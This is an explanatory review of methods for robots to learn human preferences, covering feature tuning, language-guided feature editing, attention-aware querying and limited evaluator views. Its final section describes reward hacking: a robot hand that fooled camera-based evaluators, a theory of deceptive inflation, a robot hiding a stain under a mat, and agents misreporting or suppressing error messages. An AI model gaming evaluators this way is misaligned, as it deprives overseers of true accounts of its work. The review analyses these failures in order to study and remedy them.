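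Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses people's preferences to tune the vision model instead of learning the reward directly. It has four steps:

1. A person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst.
2. The robot adjusts the model so that, measured by its features, the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is.
3. The robot compares its own behaviour with videos of expert demonstrations, using the adjusted features, and gives itself more reward the better they match.
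4. Reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a high reward.

For the second step, RAPL uses the Bradley-Terry model with distances in place of rewards. If d₁₂ is the distance from the best video to the second, and d₁₃ the distance from the best to the worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \frac{e^{-d_{12}}}{e^{-d_{12}} + e^{-d_{13}}}$$

With distances of 1 and 3, for example, the probability is 88%, and training pushes it towards 100%. RAPL measures the distance between two videos using *optimal transport*, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of the other so that the total difference between the matched frames' features is as small as possible.

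Tian and colleagues tested this in 2023 with simulated people. In one task, a simulated arm had to push two objects to a goal area together instead of one at a time. RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time with 150 rankings, roughly as often as a robot trained on the true reward, and about 45% of the time with only 25. A network that learned the reward directly from the same 150 rankings succeeded about 10% of the time or less. Doubling its rankings helped, but it still did much worse than RAPL. When the researchers checked which parts of the image each network relied on, they found that this network focused on irrelevant areas, while RAPL focused on the objects and the goal.

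RAPL had one advantage in this comparison, because it built its reward from ten expert demonstrations as well as the rankings, while the direct learner used only the rankings. But the demonstrations can't explain the whole difference, because several other vision models used the same matching procedure without the tuning and also stayed at about 10% or below. The tuned features also transferred to other robots. In a simpler simulation, features learned from videos of a short stick pushing objects helped a longer stick succeed about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for the short stick itself.

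Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) followed up with real people and a real robot arm in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*. The robot had to pick up a bag of chips, a cup and a fork. A robot that had learned by imitation often squeezed the bag in the middle, where it could crush the chips, but the user wanted it to hold the bag by the edges. The researchers used 20 human rankings to tune the features, used the resulting reward to rank many more attempts automatically, and trained the robot on those. They report that this cut the human rankings needed by a factor of five, which is useful because 200 rankings for a single task had taken them about a day to collect.

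RAPL still learns from overall preferences, which, like any unexplained choice, can leave it unclear what the person cared about. If every disliked video shows the arm passing both the espresso machine and a blue bowl, either object could explain the rankings, and the tuned features may respond to the bowl.

### Editing the features in words

A person who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" names the object and hints at the reason in one sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* therefore proposes using language to teach the robot which features matter and demonstrations to teach it how much they matter.

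ALGAE (2024), an earlier method by Andi Peng and colleagues, used language and demonstrations to add missing features to a robot's list. But the list can also include irrelevant features or define a feature too narrowly. After each correction, FLEX, the method in the 2026 paper, has a language model make up to three kinds of edit in a fixed order.

In the *add* step, the model decides whether the existing features explain the correction. If they don't, it names one new feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes Python code to compute it.

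In the *generalise* step, the model states the intention behind the correction in at most two sentences. It then broadens any features that are narrower than that intention. Distance to the laptop might become distance to electronic devices, with new code to match.

In the *mask* step, the model checks each feature separately and removes those the robot doesn't need. This step comes last so that the model evaluates the features in their final form. The robot then uses the maximum-entropy method to learn weights for the remaining features from demonstrations.

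One of the paper's test sequences shows why each edit becomes necessary. The user wants to keep coffee away from all electronics, but the scene changes between corrections.

| Scene | What the user says | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| A bowl | "Go near the bowl." | Add the bowl |
| A bowl and a laptop | "Don't spill on my laptop." | Add the laptop |
| The bowl overlaps the laptop | "Wait, ignore the bowl now." | Mask the bowl |
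| A phone overlaps the laptop | "Good, don't spill on my laptop." | None |
| A phone, but no laptop | "Don't spill on my phone too." | Generalise the laptop to electronics |

The bowl is on the list because the user wrongly thinks it matters, and it does no harm until it overlaps the laptop. In the fourth scene, the robot avoids the phone only because the phone is next to the laptop. The user sees the right behaviour and approves it, although the robot has no feature for phones.

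The researchers first tested the edits separately and in combination, in small grid worlds with simulated demonstrations. They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that starts from a long list and only removes features, and with one that asks the language model to rewrite the whole list in a single request. The table gives the normalised reward, where 1 is the best possible behaviour.

| Edits needed | Add only (ALGAE) | Remove only | Rewrite at once | FLEX |
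|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

ALGAE does worst when a feature is too narrow. It scores 0.95 when it only needs to drop an irrelevant feature, so an extra feature does little harm by itself. But it scores only 0.59 when it must also add one. If it had added the right feature, it would have ended up with the same feature list in both cases, so the lower score is probably partly due to adding the wrong one.

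FLEX makes mistakes too. In a separate test with 105 trials of each step, its language model, GPT-4o, made errors in 8.6% of the additions, 5.7% of the generalisations and 3.8% of the maskings. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one. FLEX's high rewards suggest that many of these errors do little harm, at least in these small worlds.

Twelve people then used FLEX, ALGAE and the removal-only method on a simulated robot arm, typing five corrections in a row for each. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for doing the task well, for understanding what they wanted and for leaving other parts of the task alone. Between FLEX and the removal-only method, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant. FLEX also rated highest for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants watched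 a simulation because some of the other methods made the real arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the participants' corrections with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a real arm, and FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence.

Instead of teaching their own preferences, participants saw the robot's behaviour beside the behaviour they were supposed to ask for. This would have made a missing feature easier to notice than it is at home. The tasks also suited a language model's common sense, since most people want coffee kept away from electronics, candles away from tissues and bowling balls away from wineglasses. According to the paper, FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone who wants coffee kept away from one particular wooden bowl, because it was a gift, might end up with a robot that avoids everything made of wood.

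FLEX also depends on whoever describes the scene, because its language model can generalise only over properties that someone has listed for each object. In the paper's example, the laptop and the phone are both labelled "metal" and "electronic", and the model has to use common sense to choose between the two properties. If nobody had labelled the phone as electronic, the model couldn't have made the right generalisation. FLEX also treats every correction as information about which features matter, so it learns nothing from "Stay even further away from the laptop" about how much closeness should count.

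### Learning from raw data instead

Mehta and Losey don't think users should have to build a list of features for each new task. A robot arriving on a factory floor may have no feature for the angle of a chair leg, and if it tries to explain the worker's corrections with the features it has, it will learn something wrong. Their network takes in the robot's state directly and compares a person's movement with altered versions of it. A demonstration of attaching the chair leg upright can therefore teach the robot that upright is better, even if nobody has defined "upright" as a feature.

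In 2022 they compared this method with a Bayesian one that used Jeon and colleagues' formula and was given all the relevant features. Fifteen simulated people taught a simulated arm to carry coffee close to a table or around a laptop, using two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences. The two methods did about equally well, with no significant difference. That is impressive for a network that had to work out what mattered from six inputs, though a test this small could miss a modest difference.

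A larger set of tests gave features more of an advantage. Simulated people taught a real robot arm three tasks, using one demonstration and 19 corrections for each. Mehta and Losey compared their method with FERL and with Coactive, which learns weights for a fixed list of features. The table shows their method's results after the last correction.

| Features the robot had at the start | Moving close to the table | Avoiding a laptop | Keeping a cup upright |
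|---|---|---|---|
| All | Level with both | Level with Coactive, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| All but one | Level with Coactive, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

FERL's losses are surprising because it is designed to handle missing features and received more help than the method that beat it. The simulated people gave it ten feature traces for each missing feature, and these didn't count towards its 20 inputs.

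A third comparison used DemPref as the baseline, with 500 simulated people who each gave one demonstration and ten preferences. DemPref did better than the raw-data method when it had all three features. When one was missing, it got worse as the person answered more questions, because it kept fitting the answers to the two features it had.

These experiments support learning from raw data when the list of features is incomplete, as it often will be in a home. But their data were not very raw, because the robot was given numbers such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects and didn't have to find the laptop in an image. When Tian and colleagues trained a network to predict rewards directly from images, it needed far more feedback than the version with tuned features. Mehta and Losey also tested 15 real people, who rated the robot as a better learner than the alternatives. None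 of the alternatives used named features either, so the study supports combining several kinds of feedback but doesn't show whether raw data works better than named features.

Some of the evidence in the 2024 survey weakens the survey's own argument. Bobu and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which features taught one at a time had a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but they describe the error as comparable to that of raw observations when the learned features were noisy. The survey's appendix, which recalculates the results, reports only that the advantage shrinks when novices do the teaching or when an expert teaches in a simulator instead of on a real arm. In both accounts, the benefit depends on the teacher's skill, and most of the people who will need to teach a household robot are novices.

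### Who does the work

Supporters of both approaches acknowledge that theirs takes human effort. Bobu and colleagues conclude that better-structured features improve alignment but always require more human work. Without such structure, people have to provide more demonstrations and preferences. Someone has to build a list of named features and keep extending it. Learning features without human feedback spares users this work, but a designer must then invent a substitute task that happens to bring out what people care about.

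Mehta and Losey accept that a robot should use features when it has them, and their network can take them as additional inputs. When all the features are available, their method does worse at first because it still has to learn which inputs to focus on. They also can't guarantee that the robot will learn safe behaviour unless a designer specifies a few limits by hand, such as a maximum speed or a region that the arm must not leave.

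The two approaches can be combined, but how much effort to put into each depends on how long the robot will be in use. Ten traces are not worth the effort for a single coffee delivery, but they may be if the robot will later carry soup and paint past the same laptop, since it can use the feature each time. Mehta and Losey's comparisons did not count FERL's traces against it, but they also had the robot learn each task from scratch, so it could not reuse a feature that someone had already taught it.

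## Whether people convey everything they care about

A robot that has a feature for the laptop can still learn the wrong weight for it, because the person teaching it may not have shown what they want. Suppose someone guides the arm across the table five times, holding the cup almost level each time but passing the laptop at distances from 10 to 48 cm. They may not mind how close the coffee comes to the laptop, or they may mind but have been concentrating on the cup. In the second case, the distance is an *underspecified feature*, meaning that it matters to the person but their feedback contains little information about it.

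When a feature varies erratically in demonstrations, the usual learning methods treat the person as indifferent to it and give it a weight near zero. This is often sensible, since people tend to take the most care over what matters most to them. Merker and colleagues object that demonstrators have limited attention and that controlling several features at once is physically hard. In the pushes that Losey and colleagues studied, people changed features they meant to leave alone, which supports the second point. The scene can also limit what people can show. If the laptop is at the far edge of the table, nobody gets a chance to show how the robot should pass it.

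### Why demonstrations can't settle it

Merker and colleagues give every feature its own rationality parameter, which measures how consistently the person attends to that feature:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{\beta_1\theta_1\phi_1(\tau) + \dots + \beta_k\theta_k\phi_k(\tau)}$$

The parameter and the weight appear only as a product. The product is 0 for a person who has a laptop weight of −4 but pays the laptop no attention, and also for a person who attends closely but has a weight of 0. Each trajectory is equally likely from both people, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help the robot tell them apart.

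Partial attention causes the same problem. A weight of −4 with a β of 0.1 gives the same product as a weight of −0.4 with a β of 1, and −0.4 was the faulty laptop weight that made the robot take path A. If all features share one β, the robot can't tell the overall scale of the weights, but it can still compare them with each other. If each feature has its own β, it can't compare them either.

The ambiguity also arises under other models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how ambiguous the reward remains under each of the most common models of how rewards lead to behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, and places no limits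 on how irrational the planner may be. Any reward function then fits any behaviour, even if the robot can predict everything the person will do.

A robot can't work out what someone wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior. Someone who wants to protect the laptop and plans fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants to ruin it and always does the opposite of what they want, and the second description is hardly more complicated than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs assumptions about people that it can't learn by watching them. The noisily rational model includes one such assumption, that people don't work against their own wishes, but it doesn't determine whether a person was indifferent or inattentive.

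### The same problem in choice surveys

Health economists meet this problem when they ask people to choose between options with several attributes. In *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (2022), Arora, Quaife and colleagues asked 404 health workers to choose between two jobs seven times, with each job described by six attributes such as salary and workload. Using a simple statistical model, they estimated that 100% of the community health workers ignored salary and 70% ignored the quality of the facility. Both estimates fell to 0% when they used a model that also allowed workers to care only a little about an attribute. Workload was the only attribute that still appeared to be widely ignored, by 68% of community health workers.

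Weak preferences can therefore look a lot like inattention. The better model distinguished the two by assuming a particular distribution of preferences across a population, but a robot with one teacher has no population to compare that teacher's preferences with.

Other survey evidence points towards inattention. Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, randomly assigned 1,432 Australians to different versions of a survey about states of health. In some versions, two of the five attributes were the same for both options, which left less to compare. The estimated share of people who considered all five attributes was 22–28% without this simplification and 28–54% with it. The exact shares are doubtful because the model assumed that everyone had the same preferences. Still, making the options easier to compare shouldn't change what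 people value, so some people given the harder versions were probably ignoring attributes they cared about.

Reminding people to pay attention has less certain effects. *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics, preferences* reports a survey about livestock markets. The estimated share of respondents who considered every attribute rose from 6% to 18% after a reminder under one model, but stayed below 1% under another.

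### Asking about the feature

If both explanations are plausible, the robot could ask. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) distinguishes three kinds of question. In a *label query*, the robot shows a movement and asks whether it is right. In a *demonstration query*, the robot sets up a situation and asks the person to show what to do. In a *feature query*, the robot asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether it has to hold the bottle at a certain angle.

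Cakmak and Thomaz studied which questions people ask when they are the learners. They showed 12 people two videos of each of four tasks and let them question the experimenter. The participants asked roughly 41 questions each, and 82% were feature queries. In more than a quarter of the feature queries, they asked only whether something mattered, which is the question our coffee robot needs answered.

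Eighteen other people then taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Thirteen thought its feature queries were the smartest questions. Ten found label queries the easiest to answer and five chose feature queries, but the differences in ease were not statistically significant. People took an average of 24 seconds to answer demonstration queries, 7 seconds for feature queries and 3 seconds for label queries. The researchers had scripted the questions and asked each kind in only one task, so the ratings may partly reflect the tasks.

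Yes-or-no answers could also leave out conditions. Fifteen of the 18 answered the feature queries with just a yes or no, but one participant said of pouring from different heights that "it depended". Another approved a way of pouring cereal that would work only with a full box, but didn't mention this until the questionnaire afterwards.

*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) points out that a robot also can't usefully ask about a feature that has no meaning for the person. If the robot has learned an embedding of unnamed numbers, for example, the person can't tell it whether the fourth number matters. People also can't show or judge something they care about but can't observe.

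### Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

A robot with many features can't ask about all of them without wearing people out. Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which Merker and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the demonstrations to decide what to ask about. It has five steps:

1. Calculate how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. Compare each variance with *reference distributions*, which show how much that feature varies when simulated people attend to it and when they ignore it.
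3. Find the set of neglected features that best explains all the variances together.
4. Name those features to the person and request new demonstrations that focus on them.
5. Learn the weights from all the demonstrations, trusting the old and new ones on different features.

Here are the first calculations for the five trips with the coffee.

| Feature | Values on the five trips | Mean | Variance |
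|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the cup | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 degrees | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Distance from the laptop | 10, 35, 22, 48, 15 cm | 26 | 239.5 |

The variance is the sum of the squared differences from the mean, divided by one less than the number of trips. For tilt that is 1.2/4, and for distance 958/4.

The difference between the two variances doesn't show that the person neglected the laptop, because the variance of the distance (239.5) is in square centimetres and the variance of the tilt (0.3) is in square degrees. If distance were measured in metres, its variance would be 0.024, which is less than the tilt's. Even in comparable units, distance might naturally vary more, because trips start and end in different places.

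The reference distributions deal with this. To build them, Merker and colleagues simulated people attending to each possible combination of features, drew repeated samples of ten demonstrations, and recorded the variance of each feature in each sample. Suppose that in these simulations a tilt variance of 0.3 is nine times as likely from someone watching the tilt as from someone ignoring it, and a distance variance of 239.5 is six times as likely from someone ignoring the laptop as from someone watching it. ASQ treats the variances as independent, so it multiplies the likelihoods.

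| Neglected features | Relative likelihood | Probability, if all sets start equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 1 = 9 | 13% |
| Laptop | 9 × 6 = 54 | 77% |
| Tilt | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1% |
| Both | 1 × 6 = 6 | 9% |

The robot therefore asks about the laptop. In practice, it doesn't treat all the sets equally at the start. The number of possible sets doubles with every feature, so a language model first removes any feature that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task. In the simulated scene with extra objects, the removed features were the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. This avoids pointless questions but would fail the person from the previous section whose wooden bowl was a gift, because the robot would never ask about the bowl.

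The robot then says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and requests more demonstrations. While concentrating on the laptop, the person may tilt the cup more than before. If the robot pooled all the trips, it might conclude that tilt matters less than it had thought. ASQ instead looks for the weights that maximise

$$\sum_{\tau \in D_{\text{old}}} \log P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta^{\text{old}}) + \sum_{\tau \in D_{\text{new}}} \log P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta^{\text{new}})$$

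β is high for tilt and low for the laptop in the old trips, and the reverse in the new trips. Both sums share the same weights θ, so the old trips mostly determine the tilt weight and the new trips mostly determine the laptop weight.

The question can resolve the ambiguity because it lets the robot assume that the person is now paying attention. If they still pass the laptop at varying distances, the robot can infer that they don't care about it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this kind of added assumption is necessary, but it may be wrong. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop might keep well away from it just because the robot brought it up.

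ASQ can also miss neglected features, because it treats low variance as a sign of attention. A person who can't reach far enough to take the cup around the laptop might pass 10 cm from the laptop every time. The variance would be close to zero, so the robot would have no reason to ask.

### Explaining the gap to twelve people

Merker and colleagues tested the question with 12 people and a real robot arm carrying a mug. Every participant taught the robot in three ways. In the first, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. In the second, it carried out the task as it currently understood it, and the participant had to work out what was wrong. In the third, it only asked for demonstrations. With each method, participants gave three demonstrations to a robot that had learned too little about the distance to the laptop and three to one that had learned too little about the distance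 to a person.

| Before demonstrating, participants | Mean change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Heard which feature the robot was uncertain about | +0.021 |
| Watched the robot try | −0.016 |
| Received no guidance | −0.018 |

The explanation did significantly better than either alternative, but its gain of 0.021 was about 2% of the distance between the worst and best available behaviour. Without an explanation, the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse.

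The comparison also favored the explanation, because the robot applied the separate weighting only to demonstrations from the explanation condition. Without the weighting, those demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, much like the others. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the remaining differences were not significant. The study therefore supports using the explanation and weighting together, but provides little evidence that the explanation alone led to better demonstrations.

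Merker and colleagues reply that the robot may use the weighting only after it has named the feature, because only then is it clear what the person was attending to. Participants' own accounts support this. After watching the robot, people often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn, whereas after an explanation nearly all said they had emphasised the right one. They were also less careful about everything else. When the robot named the distance to the person, participants' distance from the laptop had more than three times the spread it had without guidance.

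The named feature itself barely improved on average, partly because participants understood the request in opposite ways. Some kept the mug as far from the laptop as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behaviour as well as naming the feature.

The researchers had expected explanations to reduce workload and to be the most popular option, but found no significant difference in workload or preference. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred watching said it was easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory".

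### Replacing the extra demonstrations with questions

After people fail to demonstrate something, ASQ has them try to demonstrate it again on the robot arm. The later paper *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) has the robot ask for preferences instead.

DemPref already refines a belief from demonstrations in this way. But after the five coffee trips, the robot would start out believing that the laptop hardly matters, and would waste its first questions correcting that. The new method edits the belief before the robot asks any questions. It keeps what the robot learned about the features that the person demonstrated well. For neglected features, it discards the belief and treats all weights as equally plausible. For features that a language model labels irrelevant, it concentrates the belief near zero. Merker and colleagues call the result an *informed prior*. The robot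 then chooses questions by information gain, so it asks about the laptop, where it is most uncertain.

In simulations with a coffee cup and a kitchen utensil, the informed prior achieved 13% more normalised reward than the standard method after five questions and 11% more after ten. These averages cover 20 combinations of scene and neglected features.

The researchers then had 12 people compare simulated trajectories on a screen. They tested the informed prior alone, an explanation alone, both together, and neither. The explanation named the neglected feature and asked participants to focus on it. Each person answered ten questions about each of two neglected features under all four conditions. The table shows the gain in reward over the condition with neither, divided by the standard deviation of that gain across participants.

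| | Standardised gain in reward | Workload (0–100) | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and each helped more when combined with the other. These effects are unusually large and consistent, perhaps partly because all twelve participants started from the same simulated demonstrations, generated with a single random seed. The study therefore doesn't measure how much the benefit would vary with other demonstrations.

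Explanations also made the questions easier to answer, made their purpose clearer and reduced the workload. But they did not significantly change how well participants thought the questions covered what the robot needed to learn, which was how the study measured whether people could express themselves. Participants' overall rankings did not differ significantly either. One person wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without being told where to look.

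The researchers compared these participants with the 12 from the ASQ study to find out whether choosing is less work than demonstrating. With explanations in both cases, participants rated physical demand at 3.8 for choosing and 31.7 for demonstrating. Overall workload was 17.4 for choosing and 24.2 for demonstrating. This difference was not significant, and leaving out physical demand removed most of it. Choosing on a screen clearly spares people the effort of moving an arm, but it is uncertain whether it also takes less thought, especially because the comparison involved two small groups of different people.

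### What directed answers leave out

Telling people what to focus on removes information about how they balance one feature against another. Path B has length 1.3 and closeness 0.2, while path D, the long way round the room, has length 4.0 and closeness 0. Tilt is the same for both, so it can be left out. Someone with weights of −1 on length and −4 on closeness scores B at −2.1 and D at −4.0, so with β = 1 they choose B 87% of the time. If the robot asks them to focus on the laptop and they follow the instruction exactly, they consider only closeness and choose D 69% of the time. The robot learns that they want coffee kept away from the laptop, but not that they would rather accept a small risk than wait for the long detour.

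The method allows for this by assuming that only the named feature influenced the answer, so it doesn't mistake D for the better delivery, but it also can't learn the trade-off. The effect appeared in simulations where one feature had been neglected. Explanations helped for the first few questions, and then the learned reward declined. The method caps the overall size of the weights, so as the laptop weight grew, the other weights had to shrink, and no answer corrected them.

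The human study stopped at ten questions, so it is unknown whether real participants' results would also have declined. Merker and colleagues propose directing attention narrowly at first and broadening it as the robot learns, but haven't tested this with people. A simpler remedy would be to follow the directed questions with a few ordinary comparisons, such as B against D.

### Attention is only half of the dispute

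In both studies, the researchers told participants what to care about, reminding them before every condition to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the person. The explanations always correctly named a feature that the robot had learned too little about. Neither study used the participants' own first attempts to identify the gap. The ASQ study added their demonstrations to a fixed set, and the sequel began with a simulated person who ignored one feature completely.

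This was a reasonable way to isolate attention, but it excluded indifference, the other explanation for variation. Everyone in both studies was supposed to care about the laptop, so a robot that always attributed variation to neglect would never have been wrong. The studies also can't show whether people know what they want before a robot asks, or how they respond when it asks about something that doesn't matter to them. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters, as Cakmak and Thomaz's participants often did, and request demonstrations only if it does.

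A study could settle the dispute by having people teach a robot to move their own belongings, without a list of objectives. On half of the trips, they would also count backwards so that they could pay less attention to the task. Later, they would choose between deliveries that differed in one feature, and between deliveries where improving that feature meant a longer wait. If inattention causes the variation, counting should increase it for the features that people turn out to care about when they choose. Features that people don't care about should vary widely with or without the counting.

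The robot would ask a random half of the participants whether certain features mattered. Some questions would concern features that almost nobody cares about, to measure how often asking creates a new preference. The researchers would train every robot with the same weighting, and participants would judge the resulting deliveries by their own standards. The study would also measure how often people care about a feature that varied in their demonstrations. A robot would need this rate to decide whether asking is worth the interruption.

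## What evaluators cannot see

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between short video clips to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object. People approved because this looked like a grasp from that one camera, although the hand wasn't holding anything.

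The evaluators were watching for the grasp, unlike a demonstrator who might neglect the laptop, but a flat image gave them too little information about depth. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which they could do only because they had noticed the trick.

### Scoring a belief about what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of such cases. Their evaluator sees only an observation o(τ) of a trajectory, such as a video. The evaluator forms a belief B about which trajectories could have produced it and scores their average reward:

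$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, R(\tau')$$

The evaluator then chooses between trajectories as in the noisily rational model, but with R_obs in place of R. Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it treats R_obs as R. It searches for the policy with the highest average R_obs, written J_obs, but the person wants the one with the highest average true reward, J.

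The two averages differ by the evaluator's errors. Let Ē⁺ be the amount by which the evaluator overestimates a policy's trajectories, averaged over all its attempts, and Ē⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate them. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with the truly best one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs, meaning that the evaluator overestimates it more and rates it higher. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J, meaning that the evaluator underestimates it less but it earns less true reward. Neither definition requires the robot to intend the failure.

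They prove that training produces at least one of these failures when each trajectory always produces the same observation, the algorithm has unlimited comparisons and assumes that the evaluator saw everything, and no policy both looks best and is truly best. The proof follows from the equation above. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so either Ē⁺ has risen, which is deceptive inflation, or Ē⁻ has fallen, which is overjustification.

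A limited view does no harm if the policy that looks best is also the best. For example, an evaluator who overestimates every trajectory by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The theorem doesn't quantify how much reward the person loses.

### A robot that hides the stain

Suppose a robot has to clean a stain off a table, and a clean table is worth 1. One robot scrubs and succeeds 60% of the time. A second always covers the stain with a place mat. A third scrubs as well as the first, then lifts the mat to show that nothing is under it, losing 0.05 for the extra time. The evaluator gives 0 to a visible stain and assumes a clean-looking table has a 0.9 probability of being clean.

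| | True average (J) | Evaluator's average (J_obs) | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubs | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Covers the stain | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Scrubs and lifts the mat | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator scores the scrubbing robot 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the covering robot 0.9, so training favours the robot that never cleans anything. This is deceptive inflation. If covering were impossible, training would favour the robot that lifts the mat, because 0.55 is more than 0.54. This is overjustification, since the person would be better off with a robot that just scrubbed. (By the formal definition, covering the stain is overjustification too. It removes the underestimate of 0.06 and lowers the true reward, although it justifies nothing.)

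Being more sceptical helps this evaluator only if a robot can prove that the table is clean. Suppose the evaluator thought a clean-looking table had a 0.1 probability of being clean. Scrubbing would score 0.06 and covering 0.1, so covering would still win, because a covered table always looks clean. But the robot that lifts the mat would still score 0.55, so training would favour it, and the person would be only 0.05 worse off than with the best robot.

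The evaluator's trust may have been reasonable at first. If early robots never hid stains, nearly every clean-looking table was clean, and the evaluator's belief became false only as training changed the robot. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the robot's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would give it the right score on average, but such an evaluator could work out that average without looking at the table.

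### Adding cameras and sensors

The most direct remedy is to show the evaluator more, but extra views help only if the evaluator combines them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a robot that failed to pick up some grapes because its gripper never closed. In one camera view the grapes looked held, but two others clearly showed them still on the table. A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, received all three views and judged the attempt a success.

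Sensors inside the robot could catch some failures that a camera misses, but they miss some too. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that passed a cube from one arm to the other or inserted a peg into a socket. He shifted the objects slightly and varied their friction so that some attempts failed, then kept only the attempts that the robot's own check had recorded as successes. A classifier using only joint velocities caught 97% of the false successes with the cube but only 65% with the peg. A classifier that used the final camera image caught 99% with the cube and 94% with the peg.

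Bedi treats the joint-velocity results as upper bounds. They depended on differences of about one part in a thousand, which sensor noise in a real arm would hide. Adding force data made no measurable difference.

Each new view requires more equipment and takes time to check. Training will still reward any failure that the larger set of sensors misses. For example, if a camera can see under the place mat, the robot may earn more reward by pushing the dirt behind the table instead.

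### Modelling what the evaluator could see

A second remedy corrects the learning algorithm and leaves the evaluator's view unchanged. If the algorithm is given B, it can infer which true rewards would lead a person with that belief to give these answers.

In the stain example, let x be the reward for a clean table and y the reward for a covered stain, with a visible stain fixed at 0. The evaluator can't tell the first two apart, so their answers reveal only the average:

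$$0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9$$

The true values, x = 1 and y = 0, fit this equation, but so do x = 0.9 and y = 0.9. Those values would make covering the stain as good as removing it, and so the better policy, because covering always works. Even x = 0 and y = 9 would fit. Although the algorithm has a perfect model of the evaluator's belief, it cannot learn which values are right from any number of further comparisons of this kind.

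Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the trajectories' rewards that both leaves the evaluator's average the same for every observation and could come from a reward on individual states. The second condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. In one example, an AI agent installs software and an evaluator reads only the log. No change to the rewards of individual states would leave all the evaluator's answers the same, so the answers determine the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant. In another example, the agent can suppress error messages. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed them, so the evaluator's answers determine only an average of the rewards in the two cases.

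The researchers tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that modelled the evaluator's belief found it in three versions. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained in that case.

With a real person, someone would also have to supply B, the model of that person's beliefs. Beliefs differ between people, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a scene, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people believe about the features that matter to them. They prove that small errors in B cause only small errors in the learned reward, but the proof covers only cases without ambiguity.

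### Asking the robot, or lifting the mat

In Lang and colleagues' model, the robot has a full view of the scene, so it could tell the evaluator what the video leaves out. But if the robot learns what to report from the evaluator's approval, its reports have the same problem as its cleaning. If the evaluator would believe either report, the robot will get more approval for saying that the table is clean than for saying that the stain is under the mat. Lang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the robot can influence observations only by changing the scene.

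Researchers could instead try to extract the information from inside the robot's network, without relying on what it has learned to report. This problem is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, and in 2024 Lang and colleagues described it as unsolved. Extracting the information would also require translating the network's internal concepts into ones people use.

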